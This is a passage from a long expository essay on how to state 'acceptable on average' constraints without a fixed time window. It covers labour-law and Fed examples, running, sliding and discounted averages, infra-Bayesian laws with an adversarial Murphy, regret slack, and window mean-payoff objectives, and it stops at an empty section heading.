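# How to require that outcomes be acceptable on average without fixing a time window

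## What does a constraint on average outcomes say?

A constraint on average outcomes requires outcomes to be acceptable when good and bad moments are counted together. It does not guarantee that any particular moment will be acceptable. Labour law contains such constraints, and so do the instructions that programmers give to machine-learning systems. Whoever writes one has to decide what period the average covers.

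Suppose someone is certain that a hot stove burns but knows almost nothing else about the world. She wants to add one modest belief, that apart from the stove, life is on average not too bad. To make this belief precise, she has to choose a period to average over. If she means every day, a single bad day proves her wrong, and if she means every year, a single bad year does. If she means her whole life, she can't find out whether she was right until it is too late to use the answer.

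Legislators face the same question and settle it by specifying a period in the rules. French rules capped the national police's working week at an average of 48 hours over each half of the calendar year. A police union objected that the six-month period should roll forward with the date. Suppose an officer works 36 hours a week for three months, 60 for the next six, and 36 for the last three. Each half of the year averages 48 hours a week, but the middle six months average 60. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in its *Judgment in Case C-254/18* (2019), let France keep its fixed halves, provided that some mechanism also holds the average to 48 hours in every six-month period that straddles two of them. So even when the length of the period is agreed, whether someone has broken the rule can depend on when the period starts.

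The US central bank tried leaving the period open. Powell (2020), in *New Economic Challenges and the Fed's Monetary Policy Review*, announced that the bank would seek inflation that "averages 2 percent over time" and declined to tie it to any formula for the average. If inflation is 1 percent for four years and then 3 percent for four years, it averages 2 percent over all eight years but 3 percent over the last four, and Powell's wording allows either calculation. Brookings' *The Fed does listen* recounts that two former staff economists, Brian Sack and William English, later complained that "the lack of a clear period of averaging" greatly weakened the goal. The Federal Reserve's *2025 Statement on Longer-Run Goals and Monetary Policy Strategy* (2025) drops the average over time and keeps only the goal of 2 percent, as measured by the annual change in prices. Inflation had risen far above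 2 percent within months of the 2020 announcement, which made a plan for nudging it upwards unnecessary, so the vagueness was probably not the main reason for the change.

### Agents, losses and policies

Reinforcement learning, the study of how a program can learn from the consequences of its actions, has exact terms for all this. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* explains them using a bird that can step on one of three levers. (Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning for agents that can only partly describe their world.) Time is divided into **turns**. In each turn the agent, here the bird, takes an **action** by stepping on a lever and receives an **observation**, which is seeds or no seeds. The **loss** measures how bad the turn was, from 0 for good to 1 for bad, so the loss is 0 if the bird gets seeds and 1 if it doesn't. Many authors use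 rewards instead, where higher is better, and one can convert either into the other.

The **environment** is whatever determines the probability of each observation, given everything that has happened so far and the latest action. In the example, the three levers yield seeds with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3. A **policy** is the agent's complete rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, based on what has happened so far. A bird that always steps on the third lever has an expected loss of 0.7 per turn. The best policy is to always step on the first lever, which has an expected loss of 0.1. A policy's **regret** is its expected loss minus that of the best policy for the same environment, so always choosing the third lever has a regret of 0.6 per turn. A bird that starts out not knowing which lever is best has to try bad levers to find the good one, so it cannot avoid some regret.

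The chance that one of these levers yields seeds doesn't depend on which levers the bird used before. The same introduction also has a lever that always yields seeds unless it was the last one used, in which case the chance is one half. If all the levers work that way, the only thing the bird needs to know about the past is which lever it used last. That fact is the *state*, and a model in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action taken is a **Markov decision process**, or MDP. Most of the theory of long-run averages is about MDPs.

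### Constraint, objective and assumption

An *objective* is a quantity to make as low (or as high) as possible. A *constraint* on average loss requires only that it stay at or below some number c. Suppose a delivery robot has three policies. The slow one has an average loss of 0.05, from bumps and scrapes, and delivers 10 parcels an hour. The middle one has an average loss of 0.2 and delivers 15, and the fast one has an average loss of 0.4 and delivers 20. An engineer whose objective is low loss picks the slow policy. If she instead sets c = 0.25 and otherwise wants parcels delivered, she picks the middle one and has no reason to reduce the loss further.

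*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven ways to write such a ceiling. All seven use a "constrained MDP", an MDP with a separate safety cost and a threshold for it. Some limit the cost at every step. Others limit a total over time, which lets a good step offset a bad one, and anyone who asks for an average accepts that.

The survey also distinguishes a constraint on the *expected* cost from one that must hold *almost surely*, meaning with probability 1. Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin on its first morning and, depending on the result, performs either perfectly forever or terribly forever. Its expected loss is 0.5, so it meets a ceiling of c = 0.5 on expected loss. But its actual average loss will be either 0 or 1, with equal probability, so it fails the almost-sure version of the constraint because half of the possible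 histories exceed the ceiling.

The woman with the stove uses the same inequality differently. "Life is on average not too bad" is an *assumption* about the world and places no duty on her. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) examines what happens when engineers build a program automatically from a specification of the form "if the assumption holds, then the guarantee holds". The program fails only if the assumption holds and the guarantee doesn't. The paper compares this to a coach who promises the owners a win provided that no player gets injured. The coach can keep this promise by winning, or by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

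This problem can arise without any cheating. Bloem and colleagues also describe a flight control system built on the assumption that fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If 101 arrive, the assumption is false, and the system could stop serving every plane without violating its specification. An agent that breaks a constraint has failed at its task, but when events make an assumption false, the agent has done nothing wrong and any guarantee that depended on the assumption is lost. The choice of period therefore matters a great deal to the woman with the stove, and even more to an agent that prepares for the worst its assumptions allow. If life does go badly over the chosen period, the belief is false and no longer supports any guarantee.

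### Three averages of the same ten turns

Three kinds of average are in common use. The examples below use ten turns, numbered from 0, with losses 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0.

| Turn | Loss | Running average | Average of the last three turns | Weight in the discounted average (γ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.081 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.073 |
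| 4 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.066 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.059 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.053 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.048 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.043 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.039 |

The **running average** is the total loss so far divided by the number of turns so far. With a total loss of 4 over 10 turns, it ends at 4/10 = 0.4. A single turn can change the average less and less as the number of turns grows, because the loss is divided by a larger number.

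The **sliding-window average** is the average over a block of fixed length, wherever the block starts. With a length of three, it ranges here from 0 to 1. A constraint on it applies to every block, as the rolling six months did in the police case. *Optimising expectation with guarantees for window mean payoff in Markov decision processes* (2025) defines a looser variant in which, after some point, every turn must start at least one stretch of at most ℓ turns whose average is acceptable. With c = 0.5 and ℓ = 6, the ten turns pass, because the average over the bad patch that begins at turn 3 falls back to 0.5 after exactly six turns. They would fail a constraint on every block of six, since turns 0 to 5 average 0.67.

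The **discounted average** gives later turns less weight. It equals (1−γ) times the sum of γ^t times the loss at turn t, over all turns t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, where the **discount factor** γ is a number below 1. The factor 1−γ makes the weights add up to 1, so this is a true average. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) expresses it in terms of states, weighting each state by the discounted fraction of time that the agent spends in it. For γ = 0.9, the four bad turns contribute 0.100 + 0.073 + 0.066 + 0.059, about 0.30. The turns after the tenth together carry 35 percent of the weight, so the discounted average could end anywhere from 0.30 to 0.65.

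The discounted average has a **horizon**, the distance it effectively reaches ahead, of about 1/(1−γ) turns. That is 2 turns for γ = 0.5, 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) points out that an agent trained on discounted reward will fail to optimise behaviour that plays out over longer than the horizon. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that at γ = 0 only the immediate turn counts.

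With c = 0.5, whether these ten turns are acceptable depends on how the losses are averaged. The final running average is acceptable, although it was too high at turn 5. The turns are not acceptable when averaged over three-turn windows. With γ = 0.9, the result depends on later turns. With γ = 0.5, the discounted average is already 0.61, and no later turns can bring it down to 0.5. The order of the turns also matters. If the same losses came in reverse order, the final running average would still be 0.4, but the discounted average for γ = 0.5 would drop from 0.61 to about 0.06 (if only good turns follow), because the bad turns would come late.

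Researchers mix the three freely. According to *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic*, most leading algorithms optimise a discounted sum, but their designers judge them by total or average reward. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) does this openly. It measures average reward but uses discounted algorithms because they are better understood, and relies on a γ close enough to 1 to bring the two into line. That works in the settings it studies, but in general the choice of average changes what one can require. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of stating what an agent should do, judging each by the rankings of policies it can produce. They proved that reward averaged over unlimited time can produce rankings that reward machines (discounted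 reward with a finite memory added) cannot, and vice versa.

### Averages that settle and averages that do not

If an agent has no last turn, its running average has no final value, but it may still approach a fixed value. A sequence has the **limit** L if, for any positive margin, all its terms from some turn onwards lie within that margin of L. Suppose the losses alternate 0, 1, 0, 1 forever. The running averages begin 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.43. After an even number of turns the average is exactly 0.5, and after an odd number m it is 1/(2m) below 0.5, so from the fiftieth turn on it stays within 0.01 of 0.5. The gap 1/(2m) eventually falls below any positive margin, so the limit is 0.5.

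The losses themselves, 0, 1, 0, 1, ..., have no limit. But every sequence whose terms stay between 0 and 1 has an **upper limit** (limsup), the highest value that it keeps coming back close to, and a **lower limit** (liminf), the lowest such value. Here they are 1 and 0.

The upper and lower limits of a sequence can differ from its maximum and minimum. In the sequence 0.9, 0.4, 0.77, 0.35, 0.74, 0.33 and so on, the high terms fall towards 0.7 and the low terms towards 0.3. The maximum is 0.9, but it occurs only once. To find the upper limit, we drop the first n terms, take the smallest number that no remaining term exceeds, and let n grow. That number starts at 0.9, falls to 0.77 and then 0.74, and approaches the upper limit, 0.7. The lower limit is found the same way, using the largest number that no remaining term falls below, and is 0.3. A sequence has a limit exactly when its upper and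 lower limits are equal.

If those numbers were someone's running average, "at most 0.5 in the long run" would be ambiguous. The lower limit is below 0.5 and the upper limit is above it, so the average keeps moving between acceptable and unacceptable levels. Requiring the upper limit to be at most c is stricter than requiring the same of the lower limit, because the average must then stay below c plus any fixed positive margin from some turn onwards.

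Textbook treatments can often assume that the long-run average exists. *Average-reward model-free reinforcement learning* (Dewanto, Dunn and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a plain limit of expected running averages, which exists whenever the MDP has finitely many states and actions and the agent follows the same rule at every turn. Otherwise, the limit may not exist, for instance when good and bad stretches keep getting longer.

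### What an answer has to do

A satisfactory way of saying "not too bad on average" must not depend on an arbitrary period. Six months was workable for the French police because a directive allowed it and a court could enforce it. An agent that knows little about its world has no such authority to consult. If its belief is true for blocks of 100 turns but false for blocks of 90, then whether the belief is true depends on a choice of block length that nothing in the agent's knowledge supports.

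An agent must also be able to learn whether the statement holds. In the theory's precise version of this requirement, a set of hypotheses about the environment is **learnable** when there is a family of policies, one for each γ, whose regret goes to 0 on every hypothesis in the set as γ goes to 1. Raising γ lengthens the horizon, so early experiments carry less of the total weight. If an agent spends its first ten turns on trial and error, those turns carry almost 10 percent of the weight at γ = 0.99 and about 1 percent at γ = 0.999.

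Some sets of hypotheses fail the test however long the horizon is. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* uses an example from the computer scientist Marcus Hutter in which stepping left on the first turn leads to loss 0 forever and stepping right leads to loss 1 forever. If a second hypothesis swaps the directions, a policy that steps right with probability p has regret p under the first and 1−p under the second, whatever γ is. These regrets add up to 1, so no policy can bring both near 0.

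A statement about the first hundred turns is easy to check once those turns are over, but the number is arbitrary. Without a fixed number of turns, there may never be enough evidence to settle whether the statement is true. Bloem and colleagues run into this problem with any requirement that something happen "eventually". Nobody can detect a violation at any point, because the event may still happen later.

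## Why would an agent that plans for the worst need such a constraint?

An agent that plans for the worst prepares for the most harmful outcome its beliefs allow. If it believes only that the stove burns, it has to prepare for a life in which everything else goes as badly as possible. When life turns out better than that, the usual guarantee on its performance becomes so loose that the agent could touch the stove every day and still satisfy it. The guarantee would be tighter if the agent also believed that the rest of life is not too bad on average.

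### Worlds that no hypothesis describes

Planning for the worst addresses a weakness in ordinary learning theory, where each of the agent's hypotheses completely describes an environment. For suitable sets of hypotheses, theorems guarantee low regret as long as one of the hypotheses is true. If none is true, the environment is **non-realizable** and these guarantees don't apply.

Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, describes an agent that watches coin tosses and assumes they are independent, with a fixed but unknown bias. It predicts by Laplace's rule, so after h heads in n tosses it gives the next head a probability of (h+1)/(n+2). If the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, the prediction settles at one half, which is a tolerable approximation. But suppose the coin gives 1 head, then 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on. After those 15 tosses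 the agent gives tails a probability of 11/17, about 0.65, and the next 16 tosses are all heads. At the end of every run it favours the outcome that is about to stop, and each time it takes longer to correct itself.

An agent in the real world is always in this position, because the world is too complex for any of its hypotheses to describe fully. The world also contains the agent. As Gelb points out, a perfect model of the world would have to include a perfect model of the agent, and no agent can run a hypothesis that needs more computation than it has. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes a related difficulty between two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy comes from a certain set. The strategy that learns to do well against everything in the set may lie outside it, so a player who uses that strategy is an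 opponent the other has not allowed for.

### Laws and Murphy

Alexander Appel (Diffractor) and Vanessa Kosoy set out to solve this problem in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). The hypotheses in their theory are **laws**, which restrict what the environment may do and leave the rest open. Two examples are "every fourth digit is 0" and "after action X, the chance of seeing a 1 is between 17 and 31 percent".

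Here, a law consists of a set of states, a starting state and, for each state and action, a set of probability distributions over the next state. The agent sees only an observation that depends on the state. The theory requires each set of distributions to be convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. This requirement changes nothing for an agent that plans for the worst, because a mixture of two distributions can't have a higher expected loss than the worse of the two.

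**Murphy** is the imagined opponent who makes the choices that a law leaves open. After each action, Murphy picks one of the permitted distributions, and the next state is drawn from it. Murphy knows the agent's whole policy and wants to maximize the agent's lifetime loss. Murphy may therefore pick favorable distributions for a thousand turns if the agent will learn something from them that leads to greater losses later.

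Let L(π, Λ) be the expected discounted average loss of policy π when Murphy does the worst that law Λ allows, and let V(Λ) be the lowest value of L(π, Λ) that any policy can achieve. The regret of π under Λ is L(π, Λ) − V(Λ). Learnability is defined as before, except that regret must go to 0 on every law in the set rather than on every environment.

Suppose the real environment obeys Λ. Murphy could have done whatever it does, so it can't cause the agent more expected loss than Murphy would. The agent's expected loss is therefore at most V(Λ) plus its regret. This bound holds even if none of the agent's hypotheses describes the rest of the environment, which ordinary learning theory doesn't guarantee.

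Kosoy proved that any set of finite-state communicating laws is learnable. A law is **communicating** if, for any two of its states, some policy takes the agent from the first to the second with probability 1, whatever Murphy does within the law. This rules out traps, in which a few actions have consequences that can never be undone. In Hutter's example, one wrong step leads to loss 1 forever and no policy leads back, so the law isn't communicating. Under a communicating law, the agent can recover from mistakes it makes while exploring, and their share of the total loss shrinks as γ rises.

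### A foolish policy with low regret

David Matolcsi constructed an example of what this guarantee fails to prevent. Observing a 1 adds 10 to the loss and taking action Y adds 1, while observing a 0 or taking action X adds nothing, so losses range from 0 to 11. The actions don't affect the observations, so taking Y adds to the loss without any benefit.

An agent might play Y as long as the observations run 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and switch permanently to X at the first departure from this pattern. In a world that produces 010101... forever, this agent loses 6 per turn on average, whereas an agent that always played X would lose 5.

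Whether such a policy has high regret, as one would expect, depends on the laws in the agent's hypothesis set. Suppose that under each law, the chance of a 1 must lie between some a and b on every turn, whichever action the agent takes.

If b is at most 0.99, Murphy can't keep the pattern going for long, because it needs a 1 on every second turn and Murphy can produce each one with probability at most 0.99. The pattern therefore lasts for 2n turns with probability at most 0.99^n. The expected discounted loss from Y is then at most (1−γ²)/(1−0.99γ²), which is about 0.17 for γ = 0.999 and 0.02 for γ = 0.9999, and goes to 0 as γ approaches 1.

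If b is above 0.99, Murphy can keep the pattern going much longer, but the pattern causes an average loss of only 6 per turn, counting the wasted 1. Showing a 1 as often as possible causes an average loss of at least 9.9 per turn, so the worst case is a stream of 1s. The agent then stops playing Y almost at once, so the foolish policy does practically as well as always playing X, and its regret goes to 0 here too.

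The foolish policy therefore learns, in the technical sense, every law in the set, but still plays Y forever in the 010101 world. A Murphy with enough control to produce that pattern would do more harm by showing only 1s, so low regret doesn't require the agent to behave sensibly when it sees the pattern.

### Good luck becomes slack

The guarantee limits the agent's loss to V(Λ) plus regret, for every law Λ that the environment obeys. In the example, the environment obeys only one of the agent's laws, the one with a = 0 and b = 1, which allows anything. V is 10 for that law, but the observations actually cause a loss of only 5 per turn. The difference of 5 is **slack**, the gap between the loss a law allows and the loss that actually occurs. Low regret does not rule out foolish behaviour that adds no more loss than this, and so it does not rule out playing Y, which adds only 1.

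The same holds for any good luck that the agent's laws don't explain. Better laws reduce the slack. If the agent also has the law "the digits alternate", V is 5 under that law and the foolish policy loses 6. The policy's regret is then 1 for every γ, so an agent with low regret can't follow it.

One can then look for a sequence that the new laws don't cover. Matolcsi uses the one with a 1 at every *square-free* position (a number not divisible by any square above 1, such as 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 or 10) and a 0 everywhere else. No law with finitely many states fully determines this sequence, but simple laws describe part of it. About 60.8 percent of its digits are 1, so the average loss from the observations is 6.08 per turn. Suppose the foolish policy now plays Y for as long as the observations match this sequence.

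| Law | Largest share of 1s | Loss allowed | Slack | Does low regret rule out always playing Y? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything may happen | 100% | 10.00 | 3.92 | No |
| Every fourth digit is 0 | 75% | 7.50 | 1.42 | No |
| Every fourth and every ninth digit is 0 | 66.7% | 6.67 | 0.59 | Yes |

Under the last law, Murphy could produce the square-free sequence and cause a loss of 7.08, which is 0.41 more than a sensible agent would suffer. An agent that has this law among its hypotheses can't keep its regret low if it plays Y throughout. Its laws only have to account for enough of its good luck that the remaining slack is smaller than the extra loss from the foolish action, so the agent never has to identify the sequence exactly.

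### The stove and the proposed cure

Matolcsi illustrates the same problem with a story. An agent has learned that the stove burns its hand, and it assumes that an evil deity controls everything else. It is raining and the agent has just stubbed its toe, as it would expect from such a deity. When the rain stops, the agent suspects a trick to make it touch the stove, and keeps away. Then it finds a coin in its pocket. The sunshine and the coin together are worth more to it than an unburnt hand, so they can't have been bait. The agent never needed a plan for this situation, so its guarantee doesn't require it to avoid the stove now.

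The best fix Matolcsi had heard of is a family of laws, one for each of many values of c. Under each law, touching the stove always burns the agent, and the average loss from everything unrelated to the stove is at most c. The agent doesn't need to know in advance which value of c is right. Appel and Kosoy (2025) note in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that several laws can be true at once, and that an agent with low regret on all of its laws will do at least about as well as the most favourable true law guarantees.

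In the 010101 world, where the observations add a loss of 5 per turn, the law with c = 7 is true but leaves a slack of 2, so it doesn't rule out playing Y. The law with c = 5.5 is also true and leaves a slack of only 0.5. Since Y adds a loss of 1, an agent with low regret on that law can play it on at most about half the turns. With c = 5.1, the limit is about a tenth. Laws with c below 5 are false, so it does the agent no harm if their guarantees fail. If the values of c are closely spaced, the agent could have almost any amount of unexplained luck without gaining much room to play badly.

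All this depends on what "on average" means. Matolcsi saw only two ways to define the average, and he objected to both. He argued that good and bad runs that keep getting longer will break any such law with a fixed window, and that tying the window to γ can make the laws impossible to learn.

### Does the foolish action matter?

Kosoy's reply to Matolcsi addresses the stove, not the average-loss law. She agrees that a regret bound doesn't forbid touching the stove, but she doubts that a sensible learning algorithm would touch it. Such an algorithm typically picks a hypothesis that fits what it has seen and follows the best policy under that hypothesis. It would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis made that worthwhile.

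She also questions whether an agent can ever be sure that touching the stove is a mistake. If its hypotheses are rich enough, they will always include one in which touching the stove improves something elsewhere, and the agent has to test such hypotheses from time to time. Matolcsi accepts that exploration sometimes means a burnt hand, but he finds it strange that an agent that has already learned about the stove can lose its guarantee because the weather improves.

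Matolcsi and Kosoy also differ over what a guarantee should be about. Suppose an agent has to guess the digits of the square-free sequence, and it knows that every fourth digit is 0. If Murphy can foresee every guess on the other digits, this law guarantees only that the agent can get a quarter of its guesses right. An agent that always guesses 1 gets 61 percent right, far more than the guarantee requires, although it gets every fourth digit wrong. Matolcsi would have liked a proof that the agent learns to guess every fourth digit correctly. Kosoy cares about how well the agent achieves its goals overall and sees particular actions only as a means to that. A wrong guess might even make other digits easier to predict.

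That is a good answer for the guessing game, where the agent does well anyway, but it is less convincing for the 010101 world, where the agent loses 1 per turn without gaining anything and gets a worse overall result.

Kosoy looked for a stricter requirement than low regret. One candidate was that the agent converge to a policy that remains optimal when a little random noise is added to the law. Under noise every history has some chance of happening, so a policy that wastes effort after an unlikely history is no longer optimal. She gave up the idea because two laws can both be true, one stricter than the other, and in general no policy is optimal for both. Requiring the policy to be optimal for just *some* stricter version of the true law doesn't work either, because in one such version the wasteful action might be what brings about the good observations.

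Another possibility is to stop planning for the worst. Kosoy has asked which other decision rules keep natural sets of laws learnable. One such rule weighs the best case and the worst case in fixed proportions, but it doesn't help with the 010101 example. If anything may happen, the best case is all 0s and the worst is all 1s, and the foolish policy gives up Y within two turns in both. Under another group of learnable rules, extra freedom for the environment is never a disadvantage, which amounts to assuming that the environment will favor the agent. A rule that adds the worst cases for two different kinds of loss is not learnable in general. Whether any other rule is learnable remains an open problem. If none is, Kosoy thinks that would be a new argument for planning for the worst.

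### From theory to working agents

Appel and Kosoy generalize the theory. Their agent makes T decisions, and they call a problem learnable if some algorithm's total regret grows no faster than T^p for some p below 1, so regret per decision goes to 0. They define a quantity that measures how much regret an agent can't avoid while gathering the information it needs to tell its hypotheses apart. The problem isn't learnable if this quantity shrinks too slowly as the agent's estimates improve, but their algorithm learns it if the quantity shrinks fast enough and good estimates are available.

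They still measure regret against the worst case that a law allows, so the slack remains. A stricter standard would compare the agent with the best action in hindsight and immediately expose the waste in the 010101 example. They avoid it because earlier work found robust MDPs (MDPs in which an opponent chooses each transition from a permitted set) where this regret grows exponentially with episode length.

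The first working infra-Bayesian learning agent shows how much an agent can lose because of the slack. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) gave it two levers and told it only that the first fails with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6. These probabilities could change every turn. The agent always uses the second lever because its worst case is better, and would keep doing so even if the first kept giving better results. Aryal and colleagues defend this as correct, since an opponent could be making the first lever look attractive. But if the first lever fails 30 percent of the time and the second 60 percent, the agent loses 0.3 more per turn than it has to.

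In another of their experiments, one lever fails 30 percent of the time and the other 70 percent. In "risky" worlds, the better lever also occasionally causes a loss of 1,000. When 99 percent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a median total regret of 9.6, measured against the best policy for the actual world. An ordinary Bayesian agent that wrongly thought only 1 percent of worlds were risky had a median of about 610. When only 1 percent were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median was 39.6 and the Bayesian agent's was 0.4. Since the levers differ by 0.4 per turn, 39.6 corresponds to 99 pulls of the worse lever, which the infra-Bayesian agent chose to guard against a danger that was rarely present. Even in these very simple problems, where the agent's actions have no lasting effects, its regret grows in proportion to time.

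Speed is another obstacle, since Appel and Kosoy's algorithms can take impractically long to run. Kosoy and Pathak found the first polynomial-time algorithm for a special case, in which each law is a set of linear equations that link the agent's action to the average outcome. The algorithm's total regret grows roughly as √T. They also proved that several slightly more general versions of the problem are NP-hard, which makes a fast algorithm for them very unlikely.

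In the dispute about the stove, a simpler algorithm that they present as a warm-up supports Kosoy's view that sensible algorithms can behave better than their regret bounds require. It keeps a running estimate of which average outcomes are possible and enlarges that estimate only when an observation falls outside it. It tries any action for which it has no estimate yet, and otherwise takes the action with the best worst case among the outcomes it considers possible. Such an agent assumes its environment is roughly as hostile as it has been so far, so a sunny day gives it little reason to go back to the stove. The regret bound still allows the waste, so a guarantee for every low-regret agent requires laws that account for the good luck.

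The laws in these two papers restrict each decision separately, so a limit on average loss over many turns doesn't fit directly. Appel and Kosoy can include longer stretches by treating a whole episode as one decision and letting the law restrict everything that happens during it. A law could then limit the average loss over an episode, but the episode's length is fixed in advance, so the average would still have a fixed window.

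## Why does every fixed window fail, and when is one enough?

Matolcsi's example of a fixed-window law requires at least 35 good turns in every 100 consecutive turns. If a good turn has loss 0 and a bad turn has loss 1, this keeps the average loss over each such block at or below 0.65. Now suppose there is 1 bad turn, then 2 good turns, 3 bad, 4 good and so on, with each run one turn longer than the last. The 33rd run is bad and fills turns 529 to 561. The next 34 turns are good, and the 35 after that are bad. Turns 529 to 628 therefore contain 66 bad turns and 34 good ones, so the law is false.

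Less demanding laws also fail, but later. The 101st run consists of 101 bad turns and starts at turn 5,051, so it breaks even a law that requires only one good turn in every 100 consecutive turns. For a window of 1,000 turns, the law is broken in the 1,001st run, which starts at turn 500,501. A law with a window of n turns lasts roughly n²/2 turns at most. Applying the law only to separate blocks (turns 1 to 100, 101 to 200 and so on), as France did with its half-years, doesn't help, because turns 19,801 to 19,900 all fall within the 199th run, which is bad.

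A delay of half a million turns doesn't restore the guarantee. Matolcsi's foolish policy plays Y, which adds 1 to the loss each turn, for as long as the observations follow some pattern, in this case these growing runs. Under the 100-turn law, Murphy has to leave the pattern by turn 628, and the policy then stops playing Y. No turn has a weight above 1−γ in the discounted average, so Y adds at most 628(1−γ) to the loss. That is about 0.06 for γ = 0.9999, and it goes to 0 as γ goes to 1. A longer window replaces 628 with a larger number that still doesn't depend on γ. The foolish policy therefore learns every fixed-window law, yet it plays Y forever in a world that produces the growing runs.

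### What the running average does

The running average of this sequence varies much less than its window averages. Over the 100 turns that break the law, it rises only from 0.485 to 0.513, and in the long run it settles at 1/2. That is well below the law's ceiling of 0.65, so the law fails even though the world is acceptable on average.

We can work out the limit from the lengths of the runs, using a lemma that Hutter proved for sequences of 0s and 1s in *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (2006). Hutter's 1s are rewards, but the lemma also holds if they are losses. Let A_n be the length of the nth bad run and B_n the length of the good run that follows it.

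- If A_n/(A_n + B_n) approaches a number α, the lower limit of the running average is α.
- If A_n/(B_{n−1} + A_n) approaches a number β, the upper limit of the running average is β.

The running average rises during bad runs and falls during good ones, so it reaches its low points at the ends of good runs. At each low point, the history consists of pairs, each a bad run followed by a good run. The share of bad turns in the nth pair is A_n/(A_n + B_n), and the running average is the average of these shares, weighted by pair length. If the shares approach α, so do the low points, because the early pairs make up less and less of the history. The high points come at the ends of bad runs, and the same argument applies to them when each bad run is paired with the good run before it.

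For the growing runs, A_n = 2n−1 and B_n = 2n. The two shares are (2n−1)/(4n−1) and (2n−1)/(4n−3). Both approach 1/2, so the running average has the limit 1/2. (A discounted average with a fixed γ, taken afresh from each turn, never settles on this sequence.)

Now let each run be twice as long as the last: 1 bad turn, 2 good, 4 bad, 8 good and so on. Each good run is twice as long as the bad run before it, so α = 1/3. Each bad run after the first is twice as long as the good run before it, so β = 2/3. The running average swings between values near 1/3 and 2/3 forever.

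| After run | Growing by one: turn | Running average | Doubling: turn | Running average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (bad) | 1 | 1.000 | 1 | 1.000 |
| 2 (good) | 3 | 0.333 | 3 | 0.333 |
| 3 (bad) | 6 | 0.667 | 7 | 0.714 |
| 4 (good) | 10 | 0.400 | 15 | 0.333 |
| 9 (bad) | 45 | 0.556 | 511 | 0.667 |
| 10 (good) | 55 | 0.455 | 1,023 | 0.333 |
| 19 (bad) | 190 | 0.526 | 524,287 | 0.667 |
| 20 (good) | 210 | 0.476 | 1,048,575 | 0.333 |

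The limits of the running average depend on the ratio of each run's length to the length of the one before. If every run is r times as long as the last, the lemma gives lower and upper limits of 1/(1+r) and r/(1+r). For r = 1.1 these are 0.476 and 0.524, and for r = 10 they are 0.09 and 0.91. If the ratio approaches 1, as it does when run lengths grow like n or n², the running average settles at 1/2. Fixed windows fail in all these cases because the bad runs have no maximum length.

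### Windows that close

Engineers meet the same difficulty in systems that run indefinitely. *Optimising expectation with guarantees for window mean payoff in Markov decision processes* gives the example of a power plant that must supply 10 megawatts on average. A plant that supplies 240 megawatts for one hour a day and nothing for the other 23 meets this requirement but is of little use if nobody can store the energy.

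Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2013) proposed a stricter requirement in *Looking at Mean-Payoff and Total-Payoff through Windows*. Their field, verification theory, studies whether a system can meet its specification whatever its environment does. In their **window mean-payoff games**, two players move a token around a finite graph. The system chooses the next step at some vertices and its opponent at the others. Each step has a whole-number weight, and the system's goal is an average weight (the *mean payoff*) of at least 0.

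We can express a ceiling c on average loss in these terms by giving each turn with loss x the weight c − x, then multiplying all the weights by a positive number that makes them integers. With c = 0.5, a good turn has weight +1 and a bad turn −1. With c = 0.65, the weights are +13 and −7. A stretch of turns has an average loss of at most c exactly when its weights add up to 0 or more.

A window opens at every turn and closes as soon as the weights since then add up to 0 or more. Take the losses 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 with c = 0.5. The window that opens at the first turn closes after six turns, and the one that opens at the second turn closes after two. When a window closes, every window that opened inside it has closed too. The outer window's sum was negative when the inner one opened, so the weights since then must add up to more than 0 for the outer window to close.

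The **fixed-window objective** with length ℓ requires every window from some turn onwards to close within ℓ steps. This is the looser sliding-window constraint mentioned earlier. The **bounded-window objective** requires only that some such ℓ exist, and ℓ may differ between histories. Both objectives allow finitely many windows to stay open too long. Chatterjee and colleagues also define "direct" versions that apply from the first turn.

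Matolcsi's law is stricter about length, because the average has to be acceptable over exactly 100 turns. The advantage of letting windows close early is that any history that passes with one ℓ also passes with every larger ℓ. This isn't true of exact blocks. If the losses alternate between 1 and 0 and c = 0.5, every block of two turns passes but every second block of three fails.

If every window closes within ℓ steps, the average loss over any block of exactly n turns is still bounded, though with a slightly higher ceiling. The block consists of closed windows followed by at most ℓ−1 leftover turns, so its average loss is at most c + (1−c)(ℓ−1)/n. For c = 0.5, ℓ = 14 and n = 100, this is 0.565, which is low enough for Matolcsi's law.

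The growing runs fail the bounded-window objective for every c below 1. A window that opens at the start of a bad run can't close before the run ends, and the bad runs have no maximum length.

### An opponent who has to count

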